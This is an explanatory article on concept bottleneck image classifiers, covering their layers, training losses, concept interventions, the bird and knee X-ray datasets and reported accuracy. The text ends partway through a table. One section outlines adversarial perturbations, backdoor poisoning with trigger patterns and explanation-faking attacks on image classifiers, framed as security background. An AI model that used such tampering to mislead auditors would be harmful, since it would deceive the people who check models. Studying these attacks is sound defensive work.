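# Concept bottleneck models: architecture, training and resistance to manipulation

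## Interpretable image classifiers and the ways they can be tampered with

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores a list of named concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and then uses only those scores to compute the image's class, such as a bird's species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form. One of its examples is a radiologist grading arthritis from a knee x-ray. An ordinary network gives her only a grade, while a concept bottleneck model also shows her that it scored a bone spur as present. If she decides that the spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score and get a new grade.

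Some researchers expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to sabotage because a person can check the intermediate step. Whether they are depends on how the model works and what the saboteur can access.

### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Most of the layers form the encoder f, which turns the image x into a feature vector z = f(x). This vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that track edges, textures, shapes and many mixtures of these that have no name. A final layer computes one score per class from z, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

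The weights are the model's parameters, and training sets them. It needs labelled images and a loss function, which is a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the correct label into a single number. A usual choice for classification is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A model that gives the right species 90% then has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of images, many thousands of times:

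$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which ordinary training doesn't need but an attacker can use.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already been trained, usually on a much larger collection of images. Koh and colleagues had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, an average of fewer than 60 per species, and they fine-tuned Inception-v3 rather than start from random weights. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training, which makes it practical for developers and for anyone who wants to alter a finished model.

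### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be read

People can't interpret an image classifier's feature vectors directly, and there are two ways to address this. One is to train the classifier as usual and compute a "post-hoc" explanation afterwards, such as a saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that most affected the score. The other is to constrain the model from the start so that people can understand its intermediate steps.

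Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models constrained to be interpretable. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for a tenth of cases, the user can't tell which tenth. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history may never use race, yet an explanation based on race could reproduce most of its predictions because race correlates with both inputs. Rudin also shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which pixels are relevant but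 not what the network does with them.

Much of Rudin's evidence that interpretable models need not be less accurate comes from tabular data with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage and makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability can be built into them without losing accuracy. But Koh and colleagues provide direct evidence that adding concepts after training works less well than training on them. They took an ordinary bird classifier and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concepts from the network's internal features. The probe got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained to predict them.

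A built-in explanation guarantees only that the model computes the class from the scores it displays. The score labelled "black wing" may not track black wings, and the only way to find out is to measure whether it does.

### Examples and names

Prototype networks classify an image by scoring how closely its parts resemble a set of prototypes, which are fragments of feature space learned during training. People usually see a prototype as a patch of a training photograph, so the explanation takes the form "this patch of your bird looks like that patch of that bird". In many versions, a step called prototype projection ties each prototype to a real image patch. Chen and colleagues published the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019. Prototype networks are attractive because they need no labels beyond the class of each image.

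A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a set of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores. The developer chooses the concepts in advance, and in the original design every training image has a label for each one. Bird photographs are labelled for 112 attributes of wings, beaks and other features, and knee X-rays for ten clinical findings. This takes more work than labelling only the class, but it lets a user correct a concept score and recompute the class, which is called an intervention.

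*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same notation for both families. The output is h(g(f(x))), where f is an encoder, g is a middle layer that produces the readable scores, and h is a class layer that turns those scores into a class. The families differ in g and in what training forces its scores to mean.

### Attribute-based recognition before 2020

*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system first computed hand-designed features, such as edge strengths and colour values, from regions of the face. From these features, 65 classifiers each scored a named attribute, such as "eyeglasses" or "receding hairline", and a final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. This cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% relative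 to the previous best method. Online crowd workers produced over 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000. The accuracy of the attribute classifiers ranged from 64% for "wavy hair" to over 95% for "smiling".

The same paper also tried "simile" classifiers, which scored how much someone's mouth or nose resembled that of one of 60 reference people. They needed no attribute labels and did slightly better, cutting the error rate by about 26%. Like prototype networks, they saved labelling by relying on resemblance, but their outputs were harder to check than named attributes. They weren't quite prototype networks, since each classifier learned from many pictures of a person rather than from one stored patch.

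*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used named attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. The system learned the attributes from other animals, then looked for a match to a person's description of the new one. Its data, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. Every photograph of a given animal therefore has the same values, regardless of what it shows. Koh and colleagues later took the same shortcut of assigning attributes by class in their bird data.

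Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, noticed that a "wheel" detector trained on cars, buses, motorbikes and trains may well learn "metallic" instead, because metal surrounds every wheel it has seen. It would then fail on a wooden carriage. The true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in their training collection, but only 0.17 in a second collection. When detectors trained in the ordinary way on the first collection were run on the second, their predictions for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and likewise within each other class, reduced this to 0.28, still well above the 0.17 between the true labels.

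Their accuracy figures also indicate that the named attributes left out information the task needed. A classifier using the raw features identified the right object 58.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one using only the named attributes. Adding 1,000 unnamed attributes, chosen only because they separated groups of classes well, raised accuracy to 59.4%, but people could not interpret these added attributes.

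Neural networks trained straight from pixels to classes soon overtook these systems. *Deep Attribute Networks* (2012) replaced the hand-designed features with a deep network and kept the human-specified attributes, by its own account the first work to do so. According to Koh and colleagues, though, attribute models remained popular mainly for problems with very few training images. In 2020 they introduced a simple method for the ordinary case, which resizes one layer of any image network to have one output per concept and adds a loss term that pulls each output towards its concept label. The resulting models did slightly better than standard networks on the x-rays and slightly worse on the birds.

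Many later concept bottleneck models drop the concept labels and use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. The concept score is then the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "tail". *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows that the "tail" score goes up even on photographs that show only a cat's face.

### What an attacker can touch

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls. Three of its categories matter for comparing concepts with prototypes.

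An attacker who controls only the image at test time can make an input perturbation, a small change chosen to alter the output. The attacker uses the pixel gradient to find which way to change each pixel to increase the loss on the correct class, takes a small step, clips the result so that no pixel has changed by more than a limit ε, and repeats. A person may see no difference. In related physical attacks, black and white stickers on a road sign have fooled a sign classifier, and printed spectacle frames have fooled face recognition.

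An attacker who controls the training data can poison it by adding or modifying examples. The most important form of poisoning here is the backdoor, in which the attacker puts a small pattern, called the trigger, on some training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an image with the trigger. As NIST points out, the attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the test images. If a concept bottleneck model is trained in the original way, the attacker can corrupt its concept labels as well as its class labels.

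Finally, the attacker may hold the finished model and change its parameters directly. This is a realistic worry when an organisation builds on a trained network downloaded from somebody else. The categories overlap. For example, Baniecki and Biecek plant their backdoors by fine-tuning a trained model on images with triggers, which requires access to both the data and the parameters.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what the attacker can control. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them in calculations, such as computing gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical, but defends studying white-box attacks as a way to test models against the worst possible adversary. Baniecki and Biecek assume a white-box attacker throughout.

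The best-known defence against perturbed images is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during its own training and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. In symbols, where ordinary training minimises the loss on each image x with label y, adversarial training minimises the worst loss within reach of the attacker:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

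The perturbation is δ, and ε is its maximum permitted size. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences but reports that it lowers accuracy. It makes a model resistant to the kinds of change the developer simulated, and past defences have withstood weak attacks in their first evaluation and then failed against stronger ones. It is not designed to protect against a poisoned training set.

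### Changing the answer, or changing the reasons

NIST's taxonomy describes this kind of tampering in terms of wrong predictions. An interpretable model also outputs an explanation, and an attacker may target either the prediction or the explanation.

The familiar aim of tampering is to change the predicted class, for example so that a malignant skin lesion is classified as benign. The other aim is to change the explanation while keeping the class the same. Someone selling a model that relies on a feature it shouldn't use might do this so that an auditor sees acceptable reasons alongside correct predictions. Baniecki and Biecek came close to this when they replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with pieces of car photographs, which reduced its accuracy modestly. Their backdoors target the class and also control the explanation, either keeping it nearly the same to hide the change or supplying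 false evidence for the new class.

Prototype-based and concept-based classifiers both determine the class from the readable scores alone, so two images with identical scores must get the same class. An attacker who wants to change the class but keep the explanation innocent-looking therefore has to exploit a difference between the actual scores and what the viewer understands from them. The display may leave out small shifts in many scores, or a score may no longer mean what the viewer thinks it means. Prototypes and named concepts could differ a good deal in how vulnerable they are to these attacks.

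Baniecki and Biecek claim that concept bottleneck models resist tampering better than prototype networks. They argue that models with labelled concepts have no prototypes to swap, and that a person could more easily spot a backdoor by comparing the named concepts with the image. They therefore recommend considering these models for secure applications, although they ran their attacks only on prototype networks.

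## From image to concepts to class: the three parts of the model

An image passes through the encoder f, then the concept layer g, then the class layer h. Koh and colleagues' bird models take photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image x is a list of 268,203 numbers. The encoder, Inception-v3, reduces it to a feature vector z = f(x) of 2,048 numbers.

The concept layer computes one score per concept, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives the usual form. For k concepts and d features, the weights form a matrix W with k rows and d columns:

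$$\ell = Wz + b, \qquad p_j = \sigma(\ell_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_j}}$$

The number ℓ_j is the logit of concept j. It can take any value, and it is positive when the model rates the concept as more likely present than absent. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability p_j between 0 and 1. With 112 bird attributes, W has 229,376 weights. The class layer then computes a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores for each of the 200 species, which takes only another 22,400 weights. A softmax turns the class scores s = h(g(z)) into probabilities that add up to 1:

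$$P(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_{y'}}}$$

(Koh and colleagues use the letters differently: their g is the whole path from image to concepts, and their f is the path from concepts to class.)

An ordinary network computes the 200 class scores from many more than k features, so converting it to a concept bottleneck model means narrowing one layer to k units. This narrowing does little harm to accuracy by itself. Koh and colleagues trained ordinary bird classifiers without concept labels and got error rates of 17.5% with a 112-unit layer and 17.3% without one. The 112 units don't represent particular concepts, because a unit comes to represent a concept such as "black wing" only through training on concept labels.

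### A worked example

Consider a model with three concepts, "black wing", "red breast" and "cone-shaped beak", and two species, crow and cardinal. The numbers are invented. Someone photographs a cardinal in deep shade, and the concept layer produces the logits 2.0, −1.0 and 0.4. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.60. The class layer multiplies each probability by one weight per species and adds up the results:

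| | Probability | Crow weight | Contribution to crow | Cardinal weight | Contribution to cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.88 | +2 | +1.76 | −1 | −0.88 |
| Red breast | 0.27 | −2 | −0.54 | +3 | +0.81 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 | +1 | +0.60 |
| Bias | | | +1.00 | | 0.00 |
| **Class score** | | | **1.62** | | **0.53** |

The softmax gives crow a probability of 75%, so the model's prediction is wrong. Because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two class scores, the simplest way to explain the prediction is to subtract one class's contributions from the other's. The black wing then contributes 2.64 towards crow and the bias adds 1.00, while the red breast and the beak contribute 1.35 and 1.20 towards cardinal.

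In this explanation, the red breast counts towards cardinal even though the model rates it as probably absent, because 0.27 is more than zero. Park avoids this by comparing each concept's probability with its average over the training images. If "red breast" averages 0.50, this photograph is 0.23 below average, and the concept counts 1.15 towards crow. Explanations of this kind often depend on features the bird lacks. When Park's model identified a rose-breasted grosbeak, the two largest contributions came from the bird's belly and breast not having a solid pattern.

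If the user looks at the photograph, sees a red breast in the shadow and replaces 0.27 with 1, only the class layer has to run again. The class scores become 0.16 for crow and 2.72 for cardinal, and the probability of cardinal rises to 93%.

The other two scores do not change, including the mistaken 0.88 for a black wing. A standard concept bottleneck model treats the concepts as independent given the image, so correcting one does not affect the others. Park's model does update the other scores, as do the models in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025), which add estimates of how concepts vary together.

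An intervention changes a concept's score inside the model, and it can improve the prediction even if the concept doesn't cause the class. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee could be a good sign of arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling score could still improve the predicted grade.

### No other path to the class

The encoder processes the whole photograph, so a snowy background can still affect the class in the example, but only by changing at least one of the three concept scores. This restriction is the bottleneck, and it can be severe. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight possible combinations, so a class layer that receives only zeros and ones can distinguish at most eight species.

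A multitask network uses concepts but has no bottleneck, because it predicts both the concepts and the class from the feature vector z. Learning the concepts helps to shape the features, and Koh and colleagues' multitask network had a lower error rate on the birds (16.2%) than any of their concept bottleneck models. But the class layer doesn't receive the concept scores, so changing "red breast" from 0.27 to 1 would leave the class probabilities unchanged. The displayed concepts therefore can't be read as the model's reasons.

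Other designs keep the concept scores as inputs to the class layer and add a side channel, which carries further information from the image. Debot and Marra (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that people can rarely list every concept a task needs, and the side channel supplies what the list leaves out. But it can also outweigh the concepts. If a side channel in the bird example adds 4 to the crow's score, then after the user corrects the red breast, the scores are 4.16 for crow and 2.72 for cardinal, so the model still answers crow.

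To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra replace the side channel's output with one that doesn't depend on the image, then count how often the predicted class stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. One design they tested, from *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. The class layer receives the mixed vectors, which can hold much more information about the image than the probabilities can.

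A side channel can also make up for a class layer that is too simple. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", however accurate the concept scores are. Instead of adding a side channel, the developer can use a small neural network as the class layer, as Koh and colleagues did for the knee X-rays. The class score then still depends only on the concept scores, but it is no longer a plain sum of one contribution per concept.

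Baniecki and Biecek define the concept bottleneck model as having linear concept and class layers and no side channel, so their security argument applies most directly to that version. With a side channel, an attacker could change the predicted class without changing any of the displayed concept scores.

### Logits, probabilities, or zeros and ones

The example passed probabilities to the class layer, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) also does. When Koh and colleagues trained the class layer of their bird models on predicted concepts, they usually passed the logits instead. Researchers call both "soft" concept scores. A "hard" model passes only zeros and ones. It can round each probability at 0.5. Alternatively, as Hoffmann and colleagues describe, it can draw each concept at random according to its probability, compute the class, repeat this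 several times and average the results.

These choices can change the model's output even when the image and the weights stay the same. Rounding turns the example's concept scores into 1, 0 and 1, which raises the probability of crow from 75% to 88%. With random draws, "red breast" is present 27% of the time, and the probability of crow averages 66% over all possible draws.

Logits preserve the most detail. Logits of 2 and 6 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.998, which both round to 1. Passing logits also seems to make training easier. Koh and colleagues' joint model, which trains the concept and class parts together, had an error rate of 19.9% on the birds with logits and 22.4% with probabilities. They suspect that the sigmoid's squashing makes optimisation harder. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is less than 0.007 at a logit of 5, so very little of the gradient from the class loss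 reaches a concept whose score is already confident.

Replacing probabilities with hard values reduced accuracy less in Park's experiments. Accuracy on the birds was 67.5% for the soft model and 67.3% for the hard one, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gap was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Some of the extra detail in soft scores may be unrelated to the named concept, which is one reason to prefer hard values.

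Interventions are simple in a hard model because the user sets the concept to 0 or 1. In the rounded version of the bird example, correcting the red breast gives class scores of 0 and 3, and cardinal gets 95%. The same replacement works for probabilities but not for logits, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the direction of the mapping. The model can compute a concept's probability from an internal value, but an intervention has to find an internal value for a known concept.

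Koh and colleagues use the training data to choose a replacement value for a concept's logit. If the concept is present, they set the logit to the 95th percentile of the logits that the model gives that concept across the training images. If it is absent, they use the 5th percentile.

In the bird example, a class layer trained on logits would have different weights, say 0.5, −0.5 and −0.25 for crow and −0.25, 0.75 and 0.25 for cardinal, with no biases. The logits 2.0, −1.0 and 0.4 then give the crow 93%. If the 95th percentile for "red breast" is 3.0, the correction works and cardinal gets 92%. But if the model seldom gives this concept a high score and the 95th percentile is only 0.5, the correction fails and the crow still wins with 66%, even though the user was right.

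Koh and colleagues call the percentile rule ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why interventions helped these models less than models whose class layer had learned from true concept labels. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with setting probabilities to 0 and 1, or to 0.05 and 0.95. The choice hardly mattered for a standard concept bottleneck model, whose average accuracy over a full sequence of corrections stayed between 95.1% and 95.5%. For one of their own models, trained with interventions, the percentile rule gave 90.4% and the other two gave 97.1%.

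### How the bird and knee datasets got their concept labels

Much of the evidence on concept bottleneck models comes from one collection of bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used this collection and only six used the knee X-rays.

Wah, Branson and colleagues describe the bird collection, known as CUB, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They gathered the photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr and had online crowd workers check them. The workers also answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird, such as what colour its belly was. Each option counts as a yes-or-no attribute, which makes 312 attributes in total.

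Each answer came from one worker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed about things like whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", all of them got it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that the vote had assigned to at least ten species.

The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the labels describe the species rather than the photograph. Female cardinals are mostly brown, but if most of the cardinals in the collection are red males, the females are labeled "red breast" too, and a model that correctly scores the concept as absent loses concept accuracy. A bird facing away from the camera also still has a label for its breast.

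The ten-species cutoff also affects interventions on logits. Ten of the 200 species make up about 5% of the photographs, so for the rarest attributes, the 95th percentile of the logits lies roughly at the boundary between photographs without the attribute and those with it. The logit there may be too low for a correction to have much effect.

In the intervention experiments, Koh and colleagues use the recorded labels in place of a human expert. They correct all the options for one question together, since a person who can see that a wing is red also knows it isn't black. If a body part is out of view, they set its attributes to 0 regardless of the species label. They acknowledge that their results are optimistic, because a real expert would make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

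Caltech warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which Koh and colleagues' encoder was first trained, so the encoder may already have seen some of the birds in the test set.

The knee X-rays come from NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* (OAI), a long-running US study that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 of them, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of arthritis severity. Both the grade and the concepts are ordinal (steps on a scale), and the model predicts them as plain numbers. An intervention on a knee concept therefore replaces the predicted value with the recorded one, without using percentiles.

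Radiologists labelled the concepts separately for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. Of the 18 concepts besides the grade, Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The remaining ten record bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Two radiologists read the grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. Only one radiologist read the other concepts.

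The knee dataset also lacks some concept labels. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed these concepts only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and filled in zeros, assuming that people without arthritis had none of the features. Most X-rays of grades 0 and 1 then had indistinguishable concept labels, so the researchers merged the two grades and trained the model on a four-grade scale.

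## Training the concept layer and the class layer

Each training photograph has one label for its class and one for each concept, and a developer can fit the model to these labels in three ways. In joint training, the encoder, concept layer and class layer learn together from one combined loss. In sequential training, the encoder and concept layer learn the concepts first, and the class layer then learns to predict the class from the predicted concept scores. Independent training also fits the class layer separately, but on the true concept labels, so this layer doesn't receive predicted scores until the model is in use. Koh and colleagues compared all three. The choice affects accuracy and whether the score labelled "red breast" still tracks red breasts.

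### The joint loss

Joint training minimises the class loss plus a weighted sum of the concept losses:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{j} L_j$$

The class loss is again minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the loss for a yes-or-no concept works the same way. If c_j is 1 when the concept label is "present" and 0 when it is "absent", then

$$L_j = -c_j \log \sigma(\ell_j) - (1-c_j)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\ell_j)\bigr)$$

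Only one of the two terms is ever nonzero. The concept weight λ sets how much concept errors count against class errors. (The knee models use squared errors for both the concepts and the grade.)

Suppose the model is again choosing between cardinal and crow, this time for a photograph of a female cardinal, which is mostly brown. The concept labels describe this particular bird, so "red breast" is labeled 0. The model passes logits to a class layer that gives "red breast" illustrative weights of +1 for cardinal and −1 for crow.

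A training step starts with a forward pass, which computes the feature vector, the concept logits and the class probabilities. If "red breast" gets a logit of 0, so σ = 0.5, and the other concepts bring the probability of cardinal to 0.6, the class loss is 0.51 and the loss on "red breast" is 0.69. At λ = 0.01, the latter adds only 0.007 to the total loss. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for every weight in the class layer, concept layer and encoder, and the optimizer moves each weight a small step against its gradient.

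Koh and colleagues trained on 64 bird photographs per step, randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring them. They also increased the penalty for missing a concept that is present. By their count, concepts are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so a model could otherwise score well by mostly predicting "absent".

### Which way a concept score moves

Whether the step raises or lowers the "red breast" score depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit. The logit affects the loss in two ways. It affects its own concept loss, and because the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), that part of the gradient simplifies to

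$$\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \ell_j} = \sigma(\ell_j) - c_j$$

It also affects the class loss through the class scores. Let V_ij be the class layer's weight from concept j to class i, let P_i be the predicted probability of class i, and let y_i be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the class loss with respect to the score of class i is P_i − y_i, and that score changes by V_ij when the logit changes by 1. Adding everything up gives

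$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j} = \lambda\,\bigl(\sigma(\ell_j) - c_j\bigr) + \sum_i V_{ij}\,(P_i - y_i)$$

For the brown cardinal, the concept part of the gradient is 0.5λ and the class part is (+1)(0.6 − 1) + (−1)(0.4 − 0) = −0.8. The gradient is therefore −0.795 at λ = 0.01, −0.3 at λ = 1 and +0.2 at λ = 2. Training moves against the gradient, so at the two lower values of λ it raises the brown bird's "red breast" score. This moves the score away from the concept label but makes the bird easier to classify as a cardinal. Training lowers the score only when λ is above 1.6.

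The gradient of the class loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the class rises. With the concept score still at 0.5, the class-loss gradient outweighs the concept-loss gradient until the probability of cardinal reaches 99.75% at λ = 0.01, but only until it reaches 75% at λ = 1.

The same weights compute the "red breast" score for every photograph, and the concept loss penalizes errors on all of them, so no single photograph determines what the score means. But training may produce a compromise, such as a slightly higher score for any bird with a cardinal's crest. The score then contains information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage.

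The two losses conflict less when the labels describe the species, as in the bird data of Koh and colleagues. The brown female then shares the label 1 with the red males, and both losses raise her score. This may be why a concept weight as low as 0.01 did not visibly reduce concept accuracy on the birds. Passing probabilities to the class layer also weakens the class loss's influence, because the chain rule multiplies its gradient by σ(1 − σ). In the example, this shrinks the gradient from −0.8 to −0.2, and λ = 1 is then enough to lower the score.

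The effect of λ depends on the number of concepts because the formula adds up their losses. With 112 concepts, λ = 0.01 gives the average concept loss a weight of 1.12. With the ten knee concepts, λ = 1 gives it a weight of 10. The class and concept losses also shrink at different speeds during training. The joint training method in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compensates by multiplying λ by the running average of the class loss and dividing it by that of the concept loss. If these averages are 2.0 and 0.1, λ is multiplied by 20.

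### Fitting the parts separately

Independent and sequential training start in the same way, by fitting the encoder f and concept layer g to the concept labels alone. With n running over the training images, they solve

$$\min_{f,\,g} \sum_n \sum_j L_j\bigl(g(f(x_n)),\, c_n\bigr)$$

They then fit the class layer h on different inputs:

$$\text{independent:}\;\; \min_h \sum_n L_{\text{class}}\bigl(h(c_n),\, y_n\bigr) \qquad\quad \text{sequential:}\;\; \min_h \sum_n L_{\text{class}}\bigl(h(g(f(x_n))),\, y_n\bigr)$$

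During this second stage, f and g stay fixed, so the class part of the gradient never reaches the concept scores. The brown cardinal's "red breast" score can therefore only move towards its label.

Sequential training is the limit of joint training as λ goes to infinity. The encoder and concept layer then learn only from the concept losses. The class layer still learns from the class loss, because its gradient doesn't contain λ. As λ goes to 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer. No value of λ gives independent training, which trains the class layer on the true concept labels instead of the predicted concepts.

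*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise. The class layer learns from the kind of scores it will receive in use, and the class labels can't change what the concepts mean. However, the concept layer can't adjust to the task. If two species differ in a way the concept list doesn't capture, joint training can encode the difference in the scores, which improves accuracy but makes the scores harder to trust.

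### How accurate the first models were

Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the encoder for the birds and ResNet-18, a smaller network, for the knee X-rays. For joint training, they tried several concept weights and kept the one with the best task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy on held-out images. The chosen weight was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the knees.

The table gives their results on test images. For the knees, which are graded from 0 to 3, the error is the root mean square error (RMSE), a kind of average distance between prediction and label that penalises large misses more. The concept errors in the last column come from linear probes fitted to the standard network after training.

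| | Independent | Sequential | Joint | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, error | 24.0% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Bird concepts, error | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Knee grade, RMSE | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Knee concepts, RMSE | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.680 |

On the knee X-rays, the concept labels did not reduce accuracy and seem to have helped. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so a model that gets the concepts right has most of the information it needs to predict the grade. The 112 bird attributes describe a species less completely. Separate training raised the species error by nearly seven percentage points, and joint training removed most of that increase.

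Koh and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the input and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. As the number of training examples grows, the excess error of an independent model, relative to that of a standard one, is at most

$$r + (1-r)\,\frac{k}{d}$$

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and r is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the target. With a hundred inputs per concept, if the target's noise variance is nine times the concepts', r is 0.1 and the ratio is at most 0.11, so concept labels help a great deal. If the concepts' noise variance is nine times the target's, the bound is 0.90 and guarantees very little. Real image networks aren't linear, but the formula suggests that having clean concept labels matters more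 than having many.

On the knee data, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was also lower with the best probe (0.72) than in the bottleneck models (0.84). The bird error rates understate the difference, because always answering "absent" would be right most of the time. The F1 score, which ignores correct "absent" answers, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. These probes were linear, and a more flexible one might have predicted the concepts better, but it still wouldn't show how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

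### What corrections add

For the knee interventions, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grade on held-out X-rays. They then replaced predicted values with recorded ones in that order. Correcting two concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected groups of attributes in random order and needed several groups to produce a large gain.

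Independent models gained the most when every concept was corrected, although without corrections they did slightly worse than the others on the knee data. They gained more because full correction gives their class layer true concept labels, the same kind of input it was trained on. A class layer trained on predicted scores has adapted to the concept layer's outputs, including its mistakes.

Suppose a concept layer's score for striped wings averages 0.6 when they are present and 0.4 when they are absent. A class layer trained on those scores needs a weight of 10 to separate two species by 2 points on this concept. If a user then corrects a 0.4 to 1, the class score rises by 6, three times the separation in training, and this one concept may outweigh several others. A class layer trained on zeros and ones needs a weight of only 2, so the same correction raises the class score by 1.2. Without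 any corrections, however, that layer separates the two species by only 0.4 points on this concept.

Corrections can also fail because the concept scores have drifted from the true concept values. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. The class layer could use the model's own scores, but they no longer matched the clinical findings closely enough for a radiologist's values to work well in their place.

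In one unexplained result, replacing the three-layer class network in the knee models with a single linear layer left accuracy before correction about the same, but corrections helped less. This happened even in independent models, so the mismatch between true and predicted concepts can't be the whole reason. Task and concept accuracy are therefore not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

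Later work makes each correction more useful by choosing which concept to ask about. Chauhan and colleagues score every remaining concept by the model's uncertainty about it, plus its expected effect on the predicted class, minus the cost of asking. They set the weights on these three terms using a small validation set. With five questions per image, this improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on bird photos, knee X-rays and chest X-rays.

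Another approach, used by Park, adds a term to the training loss that trains the class layer on the true concept labels as well as on predicted concepts, to prepare it for corrections. His model, which also updates related concepts after each correction, reached 96.9% accuracy on the birds after five corrections, compared with 76.8% for a standard model with hard concept scores. Both figures are optimistic because the corrections use species-level labels, so each correction gives some information about the species itself.

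### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The error rates in the table above are from 2020. One might expect newer models to do much better on the same birds, but many do worse:

| | Encoder | Concept labels describe | Training | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues (2020) | Inception-v3 | the species | joint | 80.1% |
| Park (2026) | ResNet-18 | the species | joint | 67.5% |
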